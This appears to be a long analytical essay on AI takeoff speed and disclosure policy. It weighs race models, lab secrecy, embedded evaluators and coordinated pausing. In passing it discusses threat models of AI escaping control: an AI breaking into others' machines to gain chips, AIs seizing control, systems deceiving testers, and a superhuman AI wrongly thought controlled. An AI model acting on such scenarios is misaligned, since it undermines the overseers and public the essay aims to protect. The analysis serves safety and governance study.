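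The estimates of r may also be too high for a feedback loop in software alone, because they come from a period when computing power was growing. Many past improvements, such as the transformer, may have given their full benefit only because laboratories were buying more chips. If so, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from the same amount of research.

Eth and Davidson discuss two more obstacles to a hard takeoff. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them. Training a new generation of AI can also take months, and a takeoff can't run much faster than its slowest necessary step. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so both could speed up as the algorithms improve. Progress in image recognition partly supports this,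 since the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That took seven years, though, and nobody knows whether AI researchers could repeat it in weeks.

A laboratory's figures on how much of its coding or research AI now does would show how close it is to full automation, but they wouldn't give r, which depends on how much additional progress the extra work produces. To measure that, a laboratory would have to hold its computing power steady, increase the amount of AI labour and see how much faster its software improved.

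### A large laboratory and a modest machine

The feedback argument so far assumes a company with a vast number of chips. Such a takeoff could be very hard, but it wouldn't make AI easy to build. An outsider who learned the method would still lack the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train the first system, and would have to wait for the cost to fall.

A small group would start with far fewer copies. Suppose it has 64 chips, and each can run one AI that works as well and as fast as a human researcher. The group has then gained the equivalent of 64 researchers in a field of perhaps hundreds of thousands. If it is improving the same kind of software as everyone else, it has no reason to expect a sudden acceleration. A hard takeoff could begin on its machines only if a few dozen researchers could improve its software enormously in a few months.

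A hard takeoff in a large laboratory needs a different argument from one on a modest machine, and only the takeoff on a modest machine would also involve easily built AI.

A hardware overhang is an existing stock of chips that could run a new algorithm at great scale immediately. It partly closes the gap between easy construction and a hard takeoff. The group might train its first system on a few chips and then rent thousands more, or the AI might break into other people's machines. If one chip runs one human-speed researcher, a group that gets 100,000 chips has 100,000 researchers as soon as it copies the software onto the chips, without waiting years for factories to make them.

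But most of those chips already belong to large companies. If they have the algorithm too, the overhang helps them more than the small group, because they can start using their chips the same day. The overhang favours a small group only while it knows something that the large companies don't.

### Why a small machine might be enough

Alexander argues that a hard takeoff is plausible because the step from animal to human intelligence may be small. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach humans with nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of biological progress, he puts cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Almost all the practically important differences in intelligence would then fall between 99 and 100.

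He suspected that the difficult design work is finished well below human level. Beyond that, he thought, the main limits on intelligence are biological, such as how large a skull can fit through the birth canal, and computers don't have those limits. Once researchers knew how to build something as smart as a cow, they might reach human level by changing the number of simulated neurons in the code to 100 billion, and go past it by adding another zero.

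The evolutionary timeline supports this less than it seems to. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without nuclear weapons, and the main change over that time was in the knowledge they passed on. The numbers on the scale are also illustrative, so they aren't evidence that the last step is short.

Language models have not crossed the human range in a month either. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the best models of 2019 as barely coherent. By early 2023, models were fluent but did little better than guessing on hard science questions, and by March 2025 they outscored doctoral-level experts on them. This progress took about six years, during which developers greatly increased the size of their training runs. That is very fast compared with evolution, but it is long enough for a legislature to pass several laws.

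Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives a more specific argument for the small machine. Byrnes thinks human brains have a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack and researchers haven't yet discovered. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the whole brain fit inside a rather small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

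He guesses that a machine using such an algorithm could be trained from scratch to human level on something like a single consumer gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once people knew the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could follow it, like the recipe for the Model T bomb.

The takeoff in this scenario would be fast because the system would be easy to improve. Byrnes estimates that it would take between zero and 30 person-years to get from the first version that does anything impressive to one that outperforms humans in almost everything. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which follows the development of language models, the same progress involves millions of person-years of research.

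He attributes the difference to how the systems learn. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so they become useful early but then, in his view, run into the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, which he compares to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it much better than any human took very little more. There would also be obvious improvements to try, such as more neurons, higher speed and many copies that share what they learn.

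Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the feedback loop, because he expects this step to be so easy. He accepts that the AI would at some point become excellent at AI research and shorten the takeoff further, but he argues that by then it would already be far better than humans at most other things.

His estimates of the timing only partly fit a hard takeoff. He estimates that zero to two years would pass between the new approach looking irrelevant and superintelligence. Two years would give a legislature that knew what was happening time to act. At the low end, the AI would pass human level during a single training run, which he thinks might take a couple of weeks, and keep improving. He also starts counting before the AI reaches human level, so the takeoff itself would be shorter than the whole period.

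All these numbers are guesses that depend on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and he presents them that way. The comparison with AlphaZero may also be too favourable. A board game has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn from every result. A system that has to found a company or run a laboratory gets fewer and much slower results. Byrnes could answer with his best evidence, which is that humans manage with the same slow results.

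Someone who works on AI safety replied to the essay and put the chance of a strict version of hard takeoff at about 3 per cent. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The same person gave about a 10 per cent chance that a team of any size would make a sudden jump worth two years of progress before AI could do all AI research.

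### Why weaker versions might come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a very powerful one, and people will use it. Weaker systems will therefore have transformed the economy by the time the incredibly powerful one arrives. A small group that built the next system would be competing with others almost as capable.

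He made a testable prediction. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today, so the change would be obvious.

Christiano didn't think human evolution was strong evidence against his view. Natural selection didn't favor animals for being able to build power stations, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. Developers, however, are trying to make AI useful, and technologies tend to improve fairly steadily at whatever their makers are trying to improve.

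Yudkowsky answered him in 2021. He agreed that an invention always has an earlier, weaker version, but denied that the earlier version must have had a large effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but it was of little use as a power source. Similarly, an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may have much less than 95 per cent of the ability of an AI with all 20.

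On evolution, he replied that a small genetic change had opened up a wide range of new abilities at once. This shows that small changes can have such large effects, whatever traits natural selection favored, and a developer might make one by accident. He conceded that very large transformers may improve more gradually than brains did.

He also doubted that weaker AI would change the economy in time. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay after that is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour would hardly help. He therefore expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI could get around human institutions altogether.

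Yudkowsky's examples refute the general rule that a slightly weaker invention always has a slightly smaller effect, but they don't show that intelligence has a threshold like a nuclear reactor's. The step from chimpanzees to humans is the only direct example, and it happened in brains under natural selection, so it is weak evidence about software that people design and test.

Byrnes also argues against the gradual view that if AI improves slowly around human level, something must be preventing superintelligence without preventing impressive, nearly human-level results. He can't think of anything that would do this to a brain-like system, but data and computing power are obvious candidates for language models. In a note of July 2026, he argued that if language models do show a long run of improvements, it comes from their dependence on those two inputs, and that a brain-like system wouldn't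 share that dependence.

### Why the largest builders might come first

Christiano also thought that many people will be looking where the rewards are large, and that small ideas with big effects are rare. If he is right, the organisations with the most researchers and chips would be the most likely to find and use an algorithm for superintelligence that needs little computing power, if one exists. Even if a small team found it, a large laboratory that heard about it could run it on a thousand times as many chips.

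Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich, but he gives examples that people could have made years earlier, including suitcases with wheels, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. The Riemann hypothesis has carried a $1 million prize for decades and nobody has proved it, although a proof might look simple once someone finds it. These cases show that a valuable idea can go unnoticed for years. They are weaker evidence that a small team would notice it first, since a large laboratory could put a hundredth of its staff on unfashionable ideas and still have more people working on them than most small groups.

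His better argument is that the large laboratories might not recognise the new approach in time, and even a hundred thousand chips would not help a laboratory that was running the wrong algorithm. Until shortly before superintelligence, language models would be better at everything the new approach could do, so it would attract little money or attention. Its developers wouldn't have to impress investors, because they would need so few chips.

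The length of that unimpressive period largely determines whether large laboratories have time to copy the system. If it goes from useless to superhuman in two weeks, none of them do. If it takes two years, and in the second year is visibly learning in a way no language model can, several would probably try. Having more chips would then give them an advantage, provided they could find out or reinvent the method.

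Hibbard went further and denied that a small group could build the first human-level system, because he believed it would need computing resources that only a few institutions have. He also expected the winner of the race to be using its computers fairly efficiently already, which would leave little room for an intelligence explosion afterwards. He argued that intelligence also depends on knowledge, much of which an AI would have to gain by interacting with the world. That would take time and make the project hard to hide.

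Ten years later, the record of language models fits his prediction about resources well but his claim about efficiency badly. DeepSeek matched Grok 4 quickly and cheaply, which suggests, even allowing for the flaws in the comparison, that the first system to reach a given level can leave much room for improvement. The developer of that first system could make those improvements too.

Hibbard also questioned the idea of simply adding more neurons. Across mammals whose brains differ 10,000-fold in volume, a signal takes about the same number of steps, 2.6 on average, to get from one neuron to another. To keep that number steady, larger brains need more connections per neuron. In a randomly wired network, ten times as many neurons would need about 2.4 times as many connections each, or 24 times as many in total. Alexander's extra zero would therefore take more hardware than it seems to, although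 someone with access to a large stock of idle chips could still add it.

The point about knowledge is harder to answer. A system can read the internet and practise mathematics very quickly, but its speed does not shorten a chemistry experiment. Waiting for experiments would slow a takeoff that depended on new facts about the physical world. It would have much less effect on one that needed only better software, because most of the experiments would run on computers.

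### Evidence that would separate the views

How far language models improve will test Byrnes's starting point. In 2025 he predicted that they would never be able to found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, however much developers refined them. If they do, human-level AI doesn't need a missing insight, and an approach that uses a lot of computing power will have reached it first. If they stop improving well short of that despite much more computing power, his view becomes more plausible, but AI built on the missing insight might still need a lot of computing power to run.

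Another useful record is how much computation each new ability takes when it first appears. If new abilities keep appearing first in the largest training runs, and small groups keep matching them later, that favours Hibbard and Christiano. Strong evidence against their view would be a small team using a new kind of algorithm to do something no large model could do, or experiments in which a brain-like learner improved very steeply as its developers made it bigger.

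Christiano predicts an unmistakable economic boom, which could confirm his view before a takeoff. Yudkowsky expects the economy to look ordinary until the end, but an ordinary economy wouldn't confirm his view in the same way, because Christiano would also expect one if powerful AI were still many years away.

Current investment in AI is already slight evidence against a sudden takeoff. The reader who gave the 3 per cent estimate thought such enormous spending was about twice as likely if takeoff is gradual as if a small team suddenly produces superintelligence. By that estimate, someone who began with even odds should lower the chance of a sudden takeoff to one in three, while someone who began 95 per cent sure of it should still be about 90 per cent sure.

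## What disclosure changes, for each kind of information

A developer has to decide what to publish long before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. It helps to consider each kind of information separately, because publishing a training method can let others build the system, while publishing a forecast can lead them to prepare for it or speed up their own work.

### Methods, code and weights

In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander imagined AI development as a race between two builders. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could get out of control, so he will test his system until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and only wants to finish first, so he has less work to do and would win a fair race. Alexander wrote that safety-minded people had hoped the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage.

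Publication takes away that advantage. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out the principles of superintelligence and posts them online, but waits to build a system until the safety work is done. Dr. Amoral downloads the findings, builds the system and switches it on. The most careless person who can use the findings then decides when superintelligence gets built.

The speed of takeoff determines when the testing has to happen. If AI takes years to get from the level of a cow to far beyond human level, Dr. Good can test it at every stage. In a hard takeoff, he would have to do nearly all the testing on the cow-level system and make sure the results still held for something vastly more capable. Alexander expected this to take a lot of thought and careful work, which a rival with the same program can skip.

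Like Sutskever's email, the story assumes that the careless builder has a lot of hardware and couldn't have found the principles himself. He doesn't need that much hardware if the AI is easy to build, and if the principles are also easy to find, he could work them out without Dr. Good's website.

Bostrom similarly argued that when all developers have the same algorithms, the leading project can no longer pause without losing its lead. The developers then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the front. Some part of the control mechanism may be impossible to design until the rest of the AI works, and in Bostrom's example designing it takes another six months. A project two years ahead can take that time and stay ahead, but a project one month ahead would lose its lead to a less careful one. A larger group of close competitors is also more likely to include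 one that will go ahead without safeguards.

A short lead also makes it hard for a developer to accept a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom imagined safety measures that make an AI a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could accept the slowdown for a while and use the time to invent better controls or arrange an international agreement.

A hard takeoff makes a modest lead more valuable. If takeoff lasts two weeks, a project three months ahead can spend ten weeks on safety and still finish before its nearest rival starts. If takeoff lasts five years, the same project has rivals close behind it throughout. Publishing the method therefore sacrifices a more valuable lead in a hard takeoff, provided the project had a lead. If many groups could find the method on their own, the leader may be only weeks ahead even if it publishes nothing.

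Releasing the weights shortens the lead further, because rivals then don't have to pay for training either.

Bostrom thought openness about science and code might do little harm while advanced AI was still far off, because the information would spread anyway before the final stage. A project could start open and close later, as OpenAI did. He pointed out that this option weakens one of the main reasons for openness, since a developer that can reverse its policy hasn't credibly committed to sharing the benefits. Closing later also requires the developer to recognise the right moment to stop. In the scenario from *Foom & Doom 1*, the decisive method looks useless until shortly before superintelligence, so its inventors might publish it.

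### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about close competition into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams try to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an e of 0 nobody cares who wins, and at an e of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

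The maximum μ controls how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the best team is usually so far ahead that no other team can overtake it by skimping on safety.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

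s = μ/(en).

Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level s depends on its margin Δ over the second team. The second team could win by cutting its own safety level to just under s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. It has no reason to cut its precautions as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

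The table gives the risk of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with e set to 1 and μ to 2.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Information raises the risk because it gives some teams a reason to take fewer precautions. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking chances, and a leader that learns a rival is close has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams without any of this information all choose the same moderate level of precaution, or complete safety if there are few enough teams.

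Teams are always safest when they know nothing, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, two teams that know everything can be safer than two that know only their own capability. With enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) both at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if the teams know everything and 78 per cent if they know only their own capability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

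In this model, "information" means knowledge of capabilities, so the columns of the table correspond to publishing capabilities. Publishing a method instead lets more teams compete, which raises n, and makes them more alike, which lowers μ. Both changes usually increase the risk. With two fully informed teams at full enmity, lowering μ from 4 to 2 raises the risk from 23 to 42 per cent.

With ten teams, what they know about one another hardly affects the risk, and with a hundred the risk is 98 per cent in every column. If AI is easy enough to build that this many serious competitors emerge, the model gives little reason to hide capabilities.

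Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. They also recommended encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, and noted that secrecy about capabilities can hinder that trust.

The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Alexander's Dr. Amoral doesn't, so he might be more reckless than the formulas suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races by having participants choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved them forward faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development, much as the model predicts for a team that knows it is weak. However, the setback hit only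 the person who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would act if their choice put everyone's life at risk.

### When rivals can watch each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and never see what the others do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modeled rivals who can observe each other and react, and found that information can then make restraint possible.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward, each of which can stop for good at any time. Further progress increases the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

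Faster news doesn't always help. When the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster news can lead each to wait until the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes possible again only once the news is very fast.

Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is below the maximum speed of development, 1. The firms can agree to develop only as fast as safety research advances, and each can threaten to race if the other cheats. But a new system stays hidden for a time L before its release, so a firm that cheats gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the other notices. If g is 0.5 and systems stay hidden for six months, that lead is three months of work at full speed.

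Regardless of L, the firms race when the danger is low and can hold back when it is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if L is short, so Fudenberg and Koh concluded that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues model what happens when rivals learn who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh model what happens when they can check whether a rival is keeping a bargain. Both effects are plausible, and a single announcement could have both. Once a hard takeoff has begun, Armstrong's more pessimistic model fits better, because a firm that discovers cheating in the second week of a three-week takeoff has little time to respond. In the years before, firms have time to observe and react.

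The ease of building AI is the bigger obstacle to mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result on prompt stopping extends to more than two firms, but only if each can see all the others. Two companies can watch each other, but nobody can watch a thousand groups without knowing who they are. The number of firms may also affect how they spend their money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

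### Many AIs as a defence

Altman and Musk hoped that many AIs would hold back the occasional bad actor. In the 2015 interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, Altman said the really bad case was a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong. Musk thought it would be good to tie AI to individual human will as far as possible. On this view, publishing methods is a safety measure because it lets many people build the AIs that would hold back a bad actor.

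Bostrom replied that the existence of many AIs doesn't guarantee that they will side with humans or stay under human control. Prehistoric humans competed with one another too, but this did little to protect the other hominid species that lived beside them. If people build their AIs from the same published code, all of them may have the same control flaw, and the defenders would then fail along with the attacker. AIs could also interact in ways nobody planned, as much simpler programs did in the stock market's Flash Crash. Even if AIs reached a stable balance of power, he doubted we could be confident it would last.

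For the defence to work, he added, AIs with the same design would have to keep one another in check just because their separate owners had given them different goals, and no AI or coalition of AIs could be strong enough to seize control. Humans might then benefit as customers do when companies compete for them. But companies compete under laws that a state enforces. Without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, Bostrom thought, humans might be more like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which sought safety by joining whichever strong power looked likely to win.

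Defenders of the idea reply that owners can train a published model further for their own purposes, so copies needn't all behave alike, and a failure in one copy can warn the owners of the rest. They add that careful people may have far more hardware than careless ones, which matters more once everybody has the same method. These advantages could help a great deal in a takeoff that lasts ten years.

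In a hard takeoff, the defenders would probably not be ready. Careful owners wait until they can trust their systems, but a careless owner starts at once, so the defending AIs would be either still switched off or running before their owners knew how to control them. Alexander saw no point in giving everyone an AI in this case, because soon after the first useful systems appeared, nobody would really "have" them.

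If developers already have an easy solution to the control problem, careful owners don't need to wait, and the defence is much more plausible. It then depends on whether attack is easier than protection. Bostrom's example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. Each additional independent group with the technology raises the chance that someone releases the organism, perhaps by accident. Alexander reached a similar conclusion about fast, obedient AI. He wrote that if a system could become more powerful than the US military in a very short time and still behave well, people would have to worry about Dr. Evil after all and shouldn't give him the research.

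### Safety techniques

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was unambiguously good, as long as it didn't lead to too much disclosure of other information. A developer that keeps a control method to itself makes only its own system safer. That may be enough if only one company can build dangerous AI, but if a thousand groups can, almost all the danger comes from systems the company doesn't own. Publishing the method is therefore more valuable when AI is easy to build.

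How much publishing a control method helps depends on how likely each unsafe system is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups can build a dangerous AI and publication persuades 95 of them to use a control method that works. If each unsafe system has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, publication raises the chance of avoiding one from 37 to 95 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, publication raises it from almost zero to only 3 per cent, because the sytems built by the other five groups are still very likely to cause a catastrophe.

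A hard takeoff could make publication more effective than these figures suggest. If the first system to take off prevents the others from doing so, only that system has to be safe, and with 95 of the 100 groups using the method, it probably will be. But this holds only if the method adds very little time to a project. If it adds six months, the five groups that skip it are the most likely to finish first.

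The method also has to exist before takeoff starts and work on systems other than its inventor's. Bostrom thought an adequate solution might depend on the details of the particular AI. If so, a general description would help other builders little, and a developer that wanted to help them might also have to publish much of its system.

Careless builders are also a problem because they don't think they need the method. They would be more likely to adopt one that also makes an AI more useful, for example by making it follow instructions reliably. But publishing such a method helps competitors make their products better as well as safer. Safety papers can also reveal capabilities. From a paper on how to stop an AI from deceiving its testers, rivals can infer that someone may have an AI capable of deceiving them. A developer could reveal less by demonstrating the method on an older, weaker model,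 though the method might not work as well on the newest one.

Publication also lets outsiders improve the safety work. Bostrom suggested that safety might benefit from outsiders more than performance does, because developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe an AI is than about how capable it is. Outsiders may also have less selfish reasons for taking part. He added that the opposite could be true for an exceptionally altruistic and careful group, since some outsiders would be less conscientious than its own staff.

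To do this well, outside researchers need to experiment on the actual system. They can do that by sending questions to a model that the developer runs and monitors, without needing a copy of the weights. The work takes months, so in a hard takeoff it can help only if it happens beforehand.

By contrast, Bostrom warned that general openness about AI research might leave safety further behind. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so a new norm of openness would mainly speed up everyone else.

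### Capabilities and plans

Nobody can build a system just from knowing what it can do. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to help governments and the public prepare, and to show a government when and where it would need to intervene to take over a leading project. He accepted that this openness might also intensify the race. He was more favourable to openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it.

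Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued for openness about capabilities in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that AI companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He predicted that the leaders of a project that had built AGI would hide it for longer, fearing a public backlash, competitors and being shut down, and would meanwhile use it to build far more powerful systems.

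A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI that these people wrongly believed to be under control. If it were under control, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

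He had believed that openness would lead to an intense race that someone who cut corners on safety might win, which is close to Alexander's argument. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so an announcement would hardly speed them up. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. Finally, he decided he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had thought the answer was for good people to get AGI first, but he came to expect that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

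Kokotajlo also decided that he had thought about openness too simply, as a scale running from total secrecy to the release of code and weights. He now proposed that companies keep the weights secret but publish how well their best internal models perform once those models reach agreed test scores. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the companies use internally. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public, and employees could criticise it without asking permission. He admitted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thought this was worth accepting to have 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower studying the systems and the safety case.

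One commenter objected that informing people doesn't give them power. Whoever chose the AI's goals would still be in charge, whether that was the company or the president who took over from it.

Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can is also less certain than it was in 2025. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several leading American AI companies said in September 2026 that they supported slowing down. If they do slow down, an announcement could again lead a rival to speed up. Secrecy could also do more harm than before, because companies couldn't tell whether the others were keeping to the slower pace.

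People disagree about whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion. It would have to pay for enormous data centres, which is difficult without investors and customers. But AI workers could replace many of the employees who might otherwise reveal it. Some sceptics add that only the largest companies could produce such an explosion, so governments would have just a few places to watch. If that is right, information disclosed about capabilities has a good chance of reaching the people who need it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, however, that racing is likely to promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder.

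### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 some companies promised a more limited version of what Kokotajlo wanted. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Later that month executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

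Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes how Anthropic carried out its pledge in October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, have desks at the company and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

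The evaluators don't see customer data, and they usually don't see the models' architecture. Anthropic was afraid the architecture might leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Outsiders therefore get a close look at risks and safeguards, but not at one of the things that would help a competitor most.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz approved of the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of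 the employee-level access Altman had promised.

The companies still decide most of the terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

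Staff may also hesitate to speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

Outside reviewers have already contradicted a developer. In May 2026, METR reviewed the discussion of risks from automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). For example, METR thought a survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size.

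Establishing that a system is safe is much harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. An evaluator may therefore find that an argument for safety is bad but be unable to tell whether the system is dangerous.

### When takeoff lasts weeks, or nobody knows the builder

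If companies keep a new capability to themselves for three to nine months, as Kokotajlo estimated, a takeoff lasting a few weeks could be over before they announced it. Embedded evaluators might know within days, because they can observe a system while the company is still training it. But if they reported only at the end of a four-month assignment, their warning would come too late. Even if they warned officials promptly, the officials would have to believe them and find a law that let them intervene.

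By June 2026, Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. The Decoder reported that he wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. The agency would need that power, and the tests that trigger its use, before a hard takeoff began.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes how developers could make this kind of decision in advance, by agreeing to stop work if a model fails certain tests and to resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. When competition is close, the leader loses the option of pausing, and this agreement could restore it because rivals would stop too. The developers would have to open their systems to the auditor but not to one another. The scheme could work even in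 a takeoff of a few weeks, if the auditor tested often enough and the tests caught the problem.

The value of openness about plans depends less on the speed of takeoff, because most of the benefit comes before takeoff starts. A company that announces two years ahead that it intends to let AI take over its research gives legislators, employees and competitors two years to object or demand conditions.

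All of this disclosure comes from known builders. Six companies signed the White House document. A group of ten people with a rented cluster of chips has probably signed nothing, and no evaluator works in its office. If such a group builds the decisive system, people could read every disclosure from the large laboratories and learn nothing about that system.

The large companies' disclosures could still affect what that group does. When people learn that someone has built a system with a certain ability, they know it is possible, which can save a small team years of doubt. The same news might also lead a government to start looking for unknown builders while there is still time to find them.

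## How long an AI secret can be kept

A developer that keeps its method secret delays other builders until one of them gets it some other way. A secret that is sure to come out can still be worth keeping if the developer needs only a few months. The value of secrecy depends on how long it lasts and how much work the developer has to finish in that time.

### Four ways a secret ends

Someone who knows an AI secret may leak it, a thief may steal it, or another group may discover it independently. News that something is possible also encourages rivals to search for the method.

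Leaks become more likely as more people learn the secret. The AI safety company Conjecture, which has published its internal rules for handling dangerous ideas, worked out the odds for a group of 30. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74 per cent chance that everyone does. At 95 per cent each, the chance drops to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent it drops to 4 per cent. For each secret project, Conjecture therefore keeps a written list of the people who may know about it.

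The chance that a secret leaks depends as much on how long it must be kept as on how many people know it. If each person has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting it slip, a secret shared by 30 people has an even chance of lasting a little over two years, while one shared by 1,000 people has an even chance of lasting 25 days.

The risks of leak, theft and independent discovery add up. If each happens at a constant rate, the average life of a secret is

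1 ÷ (leak rate + theft rate + discovery rate).

If two security risks had invented rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per year, and other groups discovered the method at a rate of 0.7, the secret would last one year on average. Perfect security would remove both security risks but extend the average to only 17 months, because other groups would still find the method. If the method were so hard to find that the discovery rate was 0.01, the same security would extend the average from about three years to a hundred.

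A critic of secrecy in AI safety, who had spent much of a career around people trying to keep secrets, argued that secrecy among more than two or three people can only control how fast information spreads and can't stop it. Information rarely spreads at a constant rate. A fact may go unnoticed for years, then spread quickly once it reaches people who see why it matters. The critic added that independent discovery gets easier as general knowledge improves, so having a new idea is a sign that others may soon have it too.

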